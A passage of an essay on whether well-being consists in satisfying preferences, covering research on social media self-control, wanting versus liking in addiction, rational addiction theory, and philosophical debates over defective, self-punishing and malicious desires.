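Some people foresee that they will abandon their plans, while others expect to keep to them. In 2001, the economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi cited a survey in which 56 per cent of American high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking in five years. Only 31 per cent of those students had stopped five years later.

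If Friday and Saturday count equally, the night out leaves the man worse off by 4. Kahneman and colleagues defend counting the days equally because, they argue, how good an experience was does not depend on when someone evaluates it. The objection that the man's preference on Friday is as much his own as his preference on Thursday concerns a different question, namely which of a person's conflicting preferences should have authority.

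### How much social media use people would not have chosen in advance

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tried to measure how much of people's time on social media comes from self-control problems. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Each participant installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

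The researchers assigned two treatments at random. One group could set daily time limits for themselves. The limits took effect the next day, and most of the group could not override them immediately. Separately, the researchers paid a quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use during one three-week period.

Most people who could set limits on their phone use chose limits that restricted it and kept them until the end, though nobody paid them to. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the option to set limits for three weeks. These choices suggest that they expected to use their phones more than they now wanted to unless they had help sticking to their plans.

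The payments reduced social media use by 56 minutes a day. After they stopped, the people who had received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others for the first three weeks and 12 minutes less for the next three. Using social media less therefore seems to weaken the habit.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model much like Laibson's, in which a tempted person chooses as though each hour on the apps were worth γ dollars more than they had thought in advance. The payments put a price of $2.50 on each hour of use and changed daily use by about 0.93 hours, so changing it by a full hour would take a price of about $2.68. The limits reduced daily use by about 24 minutes, or 0.405 hours, in the first three weeks. Temptation therefore had about the same effect as a subsidy of γ = 0.405 × $2.68 = $1.09 an hour.

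Habit enlarges the effect, because time spent on the apps today makes people want to spend more time on them later. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated that without self-control problems, participants would eventually use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31 per cent below their average of 153 minutes.

The 31 per cent is about twice the reduction that the limits produced, so it depends heavily on the model. The model implies that the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but the effect shrank slightly. Other assumptions were conservative. The main estimate assumes that the limits removed all temptation, and most of the alternatives the researchers tried gave larger figures. The participants were volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, and adjusting the sample to look more like the American population also raised the estimate.

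Even if the figure is right, it measures the time people spend beyond what they would have chosen in advance, which is not the same as harm. The payments modestly raised an index of reported well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction, and there was no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that the self-control problems cost an average of about $4.62 per person over three weeks. They warn against concluding that social media harms its users overall, since people can use something too much and still get a lot out of it. The effect also varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day to social media use for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

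### Craving without enjoyment

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that people with addictions can crave a drug intensely without enjoying it much. They distinguish liking, the pleasure a thing gives, from wanting, the pull that the thing and reminders of it exert. Many scientists had thought that dopamine produced pleasure, but Berridge and Robinson think it mainly produces wanting. In their 1993 theory, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system more sensitive, so the sight of a pipe or a familiar street corner sets off stronger cravings, even if the drug gives no more pleasure than before.

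Much of the evidence comes from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do. Researchers can therefore look for signs of liking separately from how hard an animal works for food. Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues studied mice with a mutation that gave them unusually high levels of dopamine. These mice ran more eagerly towards a sweet reward than normal mice did, but showed no more sign of enjoying it.

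In another experiment, Shelley Warlow, Berridge and a colleague (2020) stimulated part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and motivation, whenever rats touched a rod that gave them an electric shock. Some of the rats returned to the rod repeatedly, even though, unlike the man with amnesia, they had many chances to learn that it hurt.

Studies of people suggest the same thing. In 1991 Richard Lamb and colleagues gave injections to a few men who had been addicted to heroin, then let them press a lever to earn more. The men worked for a low dose of morphine even though they rated its effects no differently from those of a placebo. Some people with Parkinson's disease start gambling or shopping compulsively after taking drugs that mimic dopamine. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found compulsive behaviour like this in 17 per cent of those taking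 such drugs and 7 per cent of the others.

These studies have limits. A rat's face shows how it reacts to a taste, but not whether it enjoys cocaine. The morphine study was very small, and most of the Parkinson's patients did not develop a compulsion. Many drug users still enjoy their drug, and others take it to avoid withdrawal or to forget their troubles. The evidence makes it likely that people can want something without liking it, and that this happens in some addictions, but it does not show how many addicted people no longer enjoy what they crave.

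Berridge and Robinson often put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish the pull they mean from a considered desire. A woman may feel strongly drawn to a drink whenever she passes a certain bar, yet sincerely desire never to drink again. An observer who inferred her preferences from what she drank would count the pull as a preference but miss her desire to quit.

### Addiction as a rational choice

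The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy took a very different view in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). They assumed that people with addictions look ahead, foresee how a drug will change them and choose whatever is best for them overall by their own preferences. A simple version of the model uses a stock, s, which grows each time a person uses the drug and shrinks over time. If x is the amount they use today, p is its price and ξ is how appealing the drug would be to someone with no habit, the value of today is

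u = (η/2)x² + ζxs + φs + (ξ − p)x.

In the first term, η is negative, so each further dose adds less than the one before. When ζ is positive, past use makes today's dose more rewarding, which is how the model represents a habit. When φ is negative, past use also makes the person worse off however much they take today, for example by having damaged their lungs.

A rational person who is offered a first cigarette weighs the enjoyment against the later damage and the stronger habit, and accepts only if the cigarette is worth it overall. Once the habit has grown, the smoker may be unhappy and still be right to continue, because stopping would be worse. A widower might start drinking because grief makes a drink unusually valuable to him, and rationally continue after the grief fades. On this view, the harm is real, but the person accepted it, and their choice is no evidence of a mistake.

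The model predicts that people who expect cigarettes to become more expensive will smoke less now, because a weaker habit will make the later price easier to bear. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy (1994) found this pattern in American cigarette sales. But Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst showed in 2004 that the same statistical method, applied to similar data, also makes milk, eggs and oranges look rationally addictive. Gruber and Köszegi also argued that present-biased smokers may look ahead, so even a real response to future prices would not show that people are choosing what is best for them.

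The social media experiment allowed a cleaner test because the researchers told people about the payments three weeks before they began. A fully rational user should have cut down straight away, since a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. The model predicted a reduction of about 16 minutes a day in those weeks, but Allcott and colleagues found a reduction of only about 2 minutes, or 12 per cent of the prediction. Participants correctly predicted that the payments would keep affecting them after the payments ended, so they knew about the habit but hardly acted on that knowledge.

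People with stronger addictions than social media, such as heroin, may behave differently. But Becker's assumption that people correctly anticipate how their tastes will change looks doubtful even for harmless things. Kahneman and Jackie Snell found in 1992 that people could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or a piece of music would change when they ate or heard it every day for a week.

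An addicted person's contentment is also weak evidence that they chose well. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that some addicts have no regrets because they remember a few intense highs and neglect the long stretches of mild misery between them, much as the people in the cold-water experiment neglected the extra half-minute.

Becker and Murphy show that addiction is not always irrational. Someone in constant pain who is close to death might sensibly accept a dependence on morphine. Becker and Murphy were also right that people with strong habits respond to incentives, as the participants in the experiment did when they gave up nearly an hour a day for a small payment. But neither point is enough to show that most people who become addicted foresaw what would happen and judged it worthwhile.

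### Choosing to suffer

Nobody in the cold-water experiment chose the longer trial because they wanted more pain. Kahneman and colleagues checked this by interviewing the participants, and noted that they all pulled their hands out as soon as they could. But people do sometimes choose pain because it is painful. In 2011 Brock Bastian and colleagues asked some students to write about a time they had rejected or excluded somebody, and others to write about an ordinary encounter. Those who had written about excluding someone then kept a hand in ice water for longer. Afterwards they felt less guilty than students who had also written about excluding someone but had put a hand in warm water.

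The fall in guilt suggests that some of these students wanted pain in order to feel better. If so, they may have chosen quite well, since easing their guilt was probably worth a minute of cold. Serious self-injury also often has a purpose beyond the injury. In a 2007 review of the research, David Klonsky found that people most commonly described it as a way to relieve overwhelming feelings, although many also mentioned wanting to punish themselves. When people injure themselves for relief, something less harmful could provide it, so the preference still depends on a belief that can be corrected or a need that others can help to meet.

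Other cases are harder to explain this way. Suppose a driver looked at his phone and killed a cyclist. Years later, he turns down a job he would love and refuses treatment for a painful back because he thinks he doesn't deserve a good life. He doesn't expect his suffering to help the cyclist's family or relieve his guilt. He accurately predicts how much his back will hurt, his preference stays the same from day to day, and he has no craving he would rather be without.

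A man who thinks he deserves to be badly off may refuse a treatment because he agrees with his friends that it would make his life go better. He may be mistaken about what he deserves, but that would be a moral mistake rather than one about his own good.

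## Whether harmful preferences refute the desire theory of well-being

The driver who refuses treatment for his back gets what he wants, and his back goes on hurting. Many philosophers have concluded from cases like his that well-being cannot consist in getting what we want. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) calls a desire defective if satisfying it does not make the person better off, and he states the argument like this:

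1. Some desires are defective.
2. If the actualist desire theory is true, no desires are defective.
3. Therefore, the actualist desire theory is false.

The actualist theory, again, counts the desires people actually have. The philosopher Robert Adams thought defective desires were "the gravest disadvantage of the theory", and James Griffin called a similar objection overwhelming. Heathwood thinks the argument fails even against a very simple version of the theory. On that version, each satisfied basic desire is good for the person in itself, each frustrated one is bad in itself, and the amount of good or bad equals the intensity of the desire. If a person's satisfied desires have intensities s₁, s₂ and so on, and the frustrated ones have intensities f₁, f₂ and so on, then

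well-being = (s₁ + s₂ + …) − (f₁ + f₂ + …).

Heathwood claims only that harmful desires do not refute this simple theory. He does suspect that the theory is false, because it seems to imply that a stranger's recovery benefits anyone who still wants it, even if they never hear about it.

### Bad in itself and bad all things considered

Something is bad for a person *in itself* if a life that contains it is worse than an otherwise identical life that doesn't. It is bad for them *all things considered* if their life would have gone better without it. Something can be bad in one of these senses but not the other. For example, the pain of a vaccination is bad in itself, but the vaccination may be good all things considered.

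Heathwood applies this distinction to a thirsty person who drinks from a river without knowing that it is polluted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hiker's desire to quench her thirst has intensity 6, and that the illness would frustrate desires with a total intensity of 20, such as her desires to sleep, keep her food down and finish the walk. She scores 6 − 20 = −14 if she drinks and −6 if she stays thirsty. Drinking leaves her 8 worse off, so the desire theory itself implies that it was a mistake.

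The desire theory implies that quenching her thirst was good in itself for the hiker. To see whether this is plausible, Heathwood suggests comparing only the first few minutes, before the illness begins. The hiker who drinks has a satisfied desire worth 6, while the hiker who walks on has a dry throat and a frustrated desire. The hiker who drinks is clearly doing better during those minutes.

The argument therefore works only if "defective" means one thing in the first premise and another in the second. If a defective desire is one that is bad to satisfy all things considered, the second premise is false, because the desire theory allows for many such desires. If it is one whose satisfaction does no good in itself, the river example does not support the first premise.

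The same goes for someone who knows he needs a dentist but stays away because he dreads the drill. Suppose his desire to avoid the drill has intensity 8, and months of toothache would frustrate desires with a total intensity of 30. Staying away scores 8 − 30 = −22, while going scores −8. If he were certain to die straight after the appointment, skipping it would be better for him.

The reply also applies to the man who spends the rent money on a Friday night. On Friday he gives his Saturday desires only half their weight, but the desire theory counts each frustrated desire at the strength it has when he has it. His Friday preference therefore does not by itself determine his total well-being.

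Heathwood has since changed his mind about why things like the hiker's illness are bad. In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* (2022), he tentatively argues that getting what we are averse to is basically bad for us, rather than failing to get what we want. A very simple animal might hate a smell without being able to imagine the smell's absence. It would suffer without having a frustrated desire for the smell to stop. On this view, nausea is bad for the hiker because she is averse to it while she feels it. Her dry throat is bad for her for the same reason, so the view still implies that drinking from the river is a mistake.

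### Desires that must last until their satisfaction

People sometimes get a thing after they have stopped wanting it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick compared such things to Dead Sea apples, which were said to look delicious but turn to ashes in the mouth. An unrestricted desire theory seems to imply that a man who wanted fame at twenty benefits when it arrives at sixty, even if by then he only wants to be left alone.

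Heathwood defends the desire theory by requiring concurrence, which means that a desire counts as satisfied only if the person still has it while getting the thing desired. He imagines seeing a late-night advertisement for a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair and wanting one more than anything. He gains nothing if he no longer cares about the machine when it arrives, but he benefits if it delights him, even though an advertisement produced the desire. He may still be worse off overall if he could not afford it.

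Concurrence has the awkward consequence that the history of a desire is irrelevant. Suppose a woman has longed to see the northern lights for thirty years, but on the night they appear she is cold and tired and wants it only mildly. The man beside her first wanted to see them that afternoon, but he wants it intensely. If only the intensity at the time matters, he benefits more than she does. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, thinks this is implausible and would give more weight to long-held desires and average out changes in their strength.

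He also explains disappointment differently. Someone who wants a sailing boat usually wants both to own one and to enjoy sailing it. If they buy the boat and hate sailing, they have got only half of what they wanted, so their desire merely appears to be satisfied. This explanation applies even if they still want what they originally wanted, a case that concurrence does not cover.

### Parfit's addictive drug

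In each of these cases, the desire theorist can point to a frustrated desire or one that has disappeared. Parfit designed a case in which this is much harder. He offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire will be neither pleasant nor painful, but it will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He will give you all the supplies you need. The injections and their after-effects will also be neither pleasant nor painful, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

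Most people would decline, and would regret the addiction if Parfit went ahead. But their regret might be much weaker than the morning desire. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the desire for the injection has intensity 9 and the wish to be free of the drug has intensity 2. Each day then adds 9 − 2 = 7 to the total, and a year of addiction adds 2,555. Parfit finds it implausible that the drug makes your life any better.

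A natural way to repair the desire theory would be to ignore desires that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because it would imply that the pain of a severe toothache is not bad for the woman who has it. She strongly wants not to be in that state, but she would also prefer not to have this desire, since on Parfit's account an experience that she did not mind would not be painful. The repaired theory would therefore ignore her desire.

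Parfit instead proposes counting only *global* desires, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Your preference not to be an addict already takes into account each morning's desire for the drug, so only that preference counts. He supports the proposal with a choice between fifty superb years and an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up daily satisfactions, the drab life eventually has the higher total. Parfit thinks the fifty years would be better, and expects that he would globally prefer them.

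In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood (2020) questions both the definition of a global desire and the judgement that the drab life is worse. An addict can consider this morning's injection as a whole, so it is unclear why wanting it is not a global desire. A step-by-step argument also favours the drab life. A life twice as long as the fifty years, and 95 per cent as good in each year, contains 1.9 times as much good and seems better. Doubling the length again, with the same 5 per cent reduction in how good each year is, seems to improve it further. After about ninety such steps, each year is less than one per cent as good as at the start. Someone who still prefers the original fifty years has to say which step was not an improvement.

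Self-sacrifice is a more serious problem for the global theory. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) imagines that a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill only you. You decide that their lives matter as much as yours, and pull the lever. Considering your whole life, you prefer this outcome, so the global theory seems to imply that dying was the best thing for you. A theory that adds up all your desires avoids this result, because your death deprives you of everything you would have gone on to want and get, but this kind of theory also implies that you should take the drug.

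Mariqueo-Russell keeps the adding-up theory. He admits that its verdict on the drug is counterintuitive, but thinks intuitions about such extreme cases deserve less trust than intuitions about real ones. Real addictions tend to damage people's health, finances and relationships, and so frustrate people's desires more than they satisfy them. His argument gives us reason to be less confident that Parfit's drug would do you no good. But if the drug would in fact do you no good, the argument doesn't save the theory, because one possible counterexample is enough to refute the constitutive claim.

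### Whether creating and then satisfying a desire benefits anyone

Parfit's drug gives you a new desire and then satisfies it. The philosopher Christoph Fehige describes a purer example. We paint a tree in Sydney red, then give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Few people would think we had done her a favour.

Heathwood points out that we benefit friends when we introduce them to a food they come to love, even though this creates a desire and then satisfies it. This is hard to explain if only existing desires matter. A man may have no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine that he would love. If only his present desires count, he is better off with his usual dinner, even though it barely excites him.

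Early death is an even harder case for the desire theory. A newborn has no desires about the next eighty years, but dying would deprive it of a great deal. The desire theorist can explain this loss by appealing to the desires the child would have formed and satisfied, but that means counting desires that do not exist yet.

Fehige's own solution is that frustrated desires harm us, and satisfying a desire only prevents that harm. Gaining a new desire and satisfying it therefore leaves us where we were. This view implies that a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better for a person than never having existed, and that a life with even one unsatisfied desire is worse. Fehige accepts this, but it is harder to believe than anything the desire theorist would have to say about Kate.

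A theorist who does count new satisfied desires must accept some surprising results. Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a "Brand-New Life". You would move to a city that doesn't appeal to you, befriend people you have no wish to know, and start a career that doesn't interest you. You could never return to your family. But a pill would gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life, and you would end up with far more satisfied desires than if you had stayed.

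Heathwood says that the person offered the new life would refuse it, but that it would be better for him. The theory has to compare the two lives by the desires he would have in each. Parfit showed why with a choice between going to a party and staying home with *King Lear*. A woman who stays home might be glad all evening that she did, but she might also have been glad to be at the party if she had gone. If we judged both evenings only by her actual preferences, whichever one she chose would count as better.

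Heathwood adds that refusing the billionaire does not seem irrational, although he leaves open what would make it rational. Mariqueo-Russell goes further and says that we have no self-interested reason to acquire desires just to satisfy them. But if the new life would be better for you, it is hard to see why you would have no self-interested reason to choose it. Many people who refused would think they were protecting themselves as well as their families. If they are right, the theory that adds up satisfied desires is wrong about what is good for them.

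### The grass counter

John Rawls imagined a man whose only desire is to count the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Parfit adds that the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics but would still rather count grass, so telling him more would not change his mind. Nothing in the case suggests that he will get bored or regret his choice. The desire theory therefore implies that his life may be going very well.

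Heathwood asks what is wrong with the man's desire to count blades of grass. It isn't a desire for a poor means to some further goal, since he wants to count for its own sake. It isn't wicked, and though it has no moral value, neither does collecting stamps. Heathwood sympathises with the answer that it lacks excellence, but he thinks excellence and well-being are different measures of a life. We want people we love to achieve worthwhile things as well as to be well off, so we can find the grass counter's life disappointing without thinking that he is badly off. Heathwood also points out that we would probably harm him if we stopped him counting. He says something similar about a contented wrongdoer's life.

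This reply may seem too convenient, because a defender could dismiss any counterexample by saying that the life is bad in some other way. Heathwood answers that he is using the ordinary concept of well-being, on which something's being good for a person gives that person a reason to bring it about. He accepts that the grass counter has a reason to count. Critics can agree, but add that the grass counter would have a stronger reason to do mathematics if he cared about his own good.

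Heathwood's view is more attractive when we consider shorter periods. He imagines sitting in a dentist's waiting room and enjoying the piped music, while his twin listens to a Mozart piano concerto through headphones. Each wants to hear his music as much as the other does, and enjoys it as much. Heathwood hardly seems worse off than his twin during that hour. He might do worse over the years if he tired of piped music sooner, but the desire theory would imply that too.

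The grass counter seems badly off only when we picture him counting grass for the rest of his life. This suggests that we are judging what his life amounts to, which Heathwood would say is a matter of achievement, not well-being. A critic can reply that what a life amounts to is part of how well it goes for the person. Parents who learned that their baby would grow up to count grass contentedly might feel sorry for the child, and not only about the loss to mathematics. Readers who share that feeling have some evidence against the desire theory, but other readers need not agree.

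### Wanting to be badly off

The driver who killed a cyclist wants his own life to go badly. The philosopher Richard Kraut describes a similar man who feels so guilty about his crimes that he punishes himself by taking an arduous, boring and insignificant job. His desire to be badly off is surely defective, if any desire is.

Heathwood replies that satisfying this desire is good for the man in itself, but that the good can never outweigh the bad. Being bored is at least partly wanting to be doing something else, so the job frustrates his desires all day. Suppose these frustrations come to 15 and his desire to be badly off has intensity 10. His well-being is then 10 − 15 = −5, so he is badly off and his desire is satisfied. Unlike the hiker, who was harmed because of chance pollution, this man cannot get what he wants without being badly off.

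A contradiction threatens if the desire is too strong. In Heathwood's example, the man has two frustrated desires of intensity 3, and he also wants, with intensity 10, his present level of well-being to be negative. We can try to work out how well off he is:

1. The two frustrated desires give him −3 − 3 = −6, so he seems to be badly off.
2. His desire to be badly off is then satisfied, which adds 10 and brings him to −6 + 10 = 4. He is not badly off.
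3. His desire to be badly off is then frustrated, which takes away 10 instead and brings him to −6 − 10 = −16. He is badly off after all.
4. His desire is then satisfied, which takes us back to step 2.

On the desire theory, a desire to be badly off can be paradoxical, satisfied if and only if it is not satisfied. Suppose a person has such a desire with strength D, his other desires contribute W to his well-being, and he is badly off if his total well-being is below zero. Satisfying the desire adds D and frustrating it subtracts D, so it can consistently be satisfied only if W + D is below zero, and consistently be frustrated only if W − D is zero or more. If D is 10, neither is possible when W is at least −10 but less than 10. If his only desire is to be badly off, W is zero, so there is never a consistent answer.

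Heathwood argues that the trouble comes from desire itself, not from the desire theory of well-being. If someone's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied, that desire, too, is satisfied if and only if it isn't, whatever well-being turns out to be. This puzzle resembles the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is false". Heathwood doesn't try to solve it, but suggests that perhaps nobody can have just one desire, or that such self-defeating desires are impossible. Whatever solves the general puzzle should also solve the one about well-being.

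The guilty man's desire for misery is a puzzle for everyone, but it is more urgent for the desire theorist. A hedonist can work out how well off he is from his boredom and pain, whereas the desire theorist must solve the puzzle first. Saying that he cannot have the desire is also awkward, because the contradiction depends on how well the rest of his life is going, and a slightly better day would not make a man unable to want misery. Still, an unsolved puzzle about one odd desire is not a clear case in which satisfying a desire does no good.

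### Genuine attraction

Some years after defending the simple theory, Heathwood proposed narrowing it to deal with the drug case. His 2019 paper distinguishes two meanings of "want", using an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling. Gosling imagines longing for a country walk after a morning's work when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who needs company. He visits the acquaintance with a sinking heart. He can truthfully say that he did not want to go at all, but we can also truthfully say that he must have wanted to, because he freely chose to go.

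Heathwood distinguishes two senses of wanting something. In the behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. In the other sense, the person is genuinely attracted to the thing. It appeals to them, and they tend to think of it with pleasure or enthusiasm. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters for well-being. Warren Quinn's example of a man with a strange disposition to turn on any radio he sees makes this plausible. The man doesn't want to hear anything and takes no interest in radios, so it is hard to see what good turning one on does him.

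Heathwood thinks Parfit's addict is probably like Quinn's man. If the addict reaches for the syringe every morning without finding the prospect at all appealing, he has only a behavioural desire, and satisfying it does him no good. But if the injection appeals to him, and goes on appealing to him while he has it, the theory implies that he benefits, and Heathwood accepts this. He thinks Parfit would then have done something more like introducing a friend to a new food.

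The proposal also helps explain why the drug case is confusing. In the *Opinionated Guide*, Heathwood doubts that anyone could strongly want an experience, know they were having it, continue to want it and yet take no pleasure in it. Parfit himself describes pleasures as experiences that we want while we are having them. So if the addict wants the experience of the injection while having it, that experience is pleasant, contrary to how Parfit describes the case. The word "addiction" may also mislead us, since psychologists normally apply it only to habits that cause distress or harm.

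The addict's wish to be free of the drug is harder to explain away. Heathwood compares it to the guilt that a person with a severe religious upbringing feels about an innocent pleasure. That comparison works if the wish rests on a mistake, but an addict who simply dislikes depending on a syringe may not be mistaken. Even so, the theory would count the drug as bad for him only if his dislike were stronger than Parfit supposes. Heathwood also counts cravings as attractions, which is open to question because people can crave a drug intensely without liking it much.

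The proposal often removes the contradiction in the case of the guilty man in the boring job. If he pursues misery grimly, because he thinks he deserves it, the misery doesn't appeal to him, so his desire to be badly off doesn't count and his score stays at −6. The contradiction returns only for someone whose own misery appeals to him.

Counting only genuine attraction is also open to objection. Heathwood considers a being that plays excellent chess but finds nothing appealing, and so neither enjoys winning nor minds losing. He concludes that winning does it no good, and that nothing could. Critics who think success is good for anyone with goals will disagree.

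The proposal also weakens the link between choice and well-being. Many economists prefer behavioural desires because they can infer them from what people do. We can infer from Gosling's choice that he was more disposed to visit his acquaintance than to go for a walk, but not which of the two appealed to him. Heathwood replies that making well-being easier to measure doesn't make a theory more likely to be true. This is fair, but his defence of the constitutive claim gives economists less reason to treat choices as evidence of what benefits people.

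It also brings the desire theory closer to hedonism. Heathwood believes that being attracted to something while believing that it is happening is the same as taking pleasure in it. The two theories still differ about people with false beliefs, such as the contented man whose friends deceive him, because he gets the pleasure without his desire being satisfied.

### What a critic must believe and a defender must accept

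Polluted rivers, missed dental appointments and ordinary addictions do not refute the desire theory, because the theory already implies that they are bad for people overall. A critic needs an example of someone who is genuinely attracted to a thing for its own sake, stays attracted while getting it and frustrates no other desires that matter to them, but gains nothing by it. The critic must also believe that the person lacks well-being, rather than achievement or virtue. People who think the contented grass counter is badly off, for his own sake, believe this. A critic could instead deny that gaining a new desire and satisfying it always makes a life better, as someone might who thinks that the billionaire's offer would harm them.

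A defender of the desire theory has to accept that the grass counter may be as well off as a great mathematician, if he is as strongly attracted to his lawns as she is to her theorems. One who adds up satisfied desires, as Heathwood does, must also accept that the billionaire's pill would improve the life of someone who now dreads taking it. Neither conclusion is contradictory, and Heathwood makes the first easier to believe by separating well-being from the other things we admire in a life. The second remains hard to accept, because the person who refuses the pill may fully understand how much they would enjoy the new life and still think that losing the old one would be bad for them.

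## Malicious preferences and preferences about other people

The grass counter and the guilty man in the boring job harm nobody else by getting what they want. Gabriel's second problem was that people also have preferences about others, and sometimes want them to suffer. People tend to confuse three questions about such a preference: whether satisfying it benefits the person who has it, whether it is good that they benefit, if so, and whether anyone else should help to satisfy it or give it any weight in deciding what to do.

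Someone could think that a bully gains from bullying, that it would be better if he gained nothing, and that his teacher should ignore his gain. Only the first claim bears on whether well-being consists in getting what we prefer.

### A terrorist who gets what he wants

The philosopher Fred Feldman imagined a terrorist who hates children, wants above all to see them suffer, and devotes his life to a successful campaign of terror. If his crimes frustrate none of his other strong desires, the desire theory implies that his life is going very well for him. Critics use cases like this in the argument from defective desires.

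Heathwood accepts that the terrorist is well off, but he does not think that this is good or that anyone should allow the man to continue. He argues that our outrage supports his view. Part of what infuriates us is that such a horrible person is doing so well, and if he were not, we would not have that injustice to resent. People often feel something similar when they learn that a war criminal died peacefully in a comfortable villa.

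On the opposing view, satisfying a cruel desire like the terrorist's is worthless to the person who has it, or even bad for him in itself. Perfectionists can explain this by saying that cruelty makes someone a worse specimen of a human being.

Someone who holds the opposing view can also explain much of our outrage. The war criminal had comfort, safety and good food, which nearly every theory counts as benefits, and he deserved none of them. To test Heathwood's argument, we need a man whose only possible benefit is the satisfaction of his cruel desires. Suppose the terrorist lives in a bare room and his only satisfaction is hearing that children have suffered. We would still be outraged, but it is hard to tell how much of our outrage would be resentment of his good fortune and how much would be horror at what he had done.

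Even if we do resent the terrorist's good fortune, we may be resenting his pleasure rather than the satisfaction of his desire. Suppose the police rescue all the children and send him false reports, so that he is as delighted as before. A hedonist would say that the rescue made no difference to his well-being, while a desire theorist would have to say that it made him much worse off, because what he wanted did not happen. If he lost nothing, any benefit he got came from his delight.

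Heathwood's position also bears on what other people have reason to do. We usually think we have some reason to give a stranger an aspirin if it would help her. If every benefit gave everyone a reason to provide it, we would have some reason, however slight, to let the terrorist carry on. Heathwood avoids this by distinguishing what is good for a person from what is good overall. What is good for the terrorist gives the terrorist a reason to act, but the rest of us have a reason only if the outcome would be good overall, which may depend on whether people deserve their well-being and where it comes from.

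This position is coherent, but people who think that a benefit to anyone always counts for something will find it hard to accept. They may prefer to say that the terrorist gains nothing, though the convenience of that conclusion is no evidence that it is true.

### Counting a torturer's gain

Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) discusses an objection to this view by Amartya Sen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor man's well-being is 4 and a rich man's is 11. The government could tax the rich man to help the poor one, raising the poor man's well-being to 9 and lowering the rich man's to 8. Or it could let the poor man, who is a sadist, torture the rich one, which would also result in 9 and 8.

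Both policies raise the total from 15 to 17. Anyone who judges outcomes by well-being alone must therefore say the two are equally good. Sen thought this showed that we also need to know where people's well-being comes from.

He assumes that the torturer gains as much from torture as he would from the money, so his case cannot show that satisfying a cruel preference does not benefit the person who has it. If the torturer gained nothing, the total would fall to 12, and a utilitarian could easily explain why torture was worse than taxation.

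The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare had a different defence. He admitted that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering it caused, it ought to be satisfied, but said no actual Nazi had a desire that intense. Chang replies that large numbers of persecutors can make up for weak desires. If persecution costs each victim 1,000 units of well-being and gives each persecutor only 1, it raises total well-being whenever there are more than 1,000 persecutors for every victim.

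Hare also argued that we should not rely on our moral intuitions in fantastic cases, because we learn them from ordinary ones. But some of the relevant cases are ordinary. Chang asks whether racist preferences should count at all in favour of segregation, or xenophobic ones in favour of restricting immigration. If they do, even mild prejudice could decide the matter when the other considerations are evenly balanced.

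### Dworkin's external preferences

Many people would like their neighbours not to read pornography, even in private. Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, asks how a utilitarian could oppose a ban if these people's preferences outweighed those of the readers. His answer relies on his earlier distinction between *personal* preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, and *external* preferences, which are for other people to have or lack such things. A white applicant to a law school might want it to exclude black students because he would face less competition, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one.

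External preferences can be affectionate too. Dworkin imagines that many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice as much as anyone else's. Suppose a village has to choose between chess and dancing in its hall on Fridays. The council holds a vote in which residents say how strongly they want each, and it adds up the answers.

- Sarah wants chess, with strength 5.
- Tom and Una each want dancing, with strength 3.
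- Vic and Wendy each want dancing, with strength 1.

Dancing wins by 8 to 5. But Vic and Wendy are also devoted to Sarah and want her to get her way, Vic with strength 3 and Wendy with strength 2. If the council counts these preferences, chess wins by 10 to 8. Sarah's wish to play chess now has a weight of 10 instead of 5 because two other people are fond of her, and Tom and Una lose because nobody is fond of them in the same way.

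Dworkin had called this a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody's preferences count twice. Vic's devotion to Sarah is Vic's own preference, and ignoring it would treat him as less than an equal. Dworkin replied that Hart would be right if each villager had only one ballot. Vic would then have to give up his vote for dancing to support Sarah, and the council would cheat him by discarding his ballot. But when the council adds up preferences, Vic can support Sarah and still have his preference for dancing counted in full.

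This reply does not settle whether Vic's preference about Sarah should also count. Chang points out that counting it looks like double counting only if we have already decided that it should not count. Dworkin agrees that he meant the phrase "double counting" to summarise his argument rather than make it.

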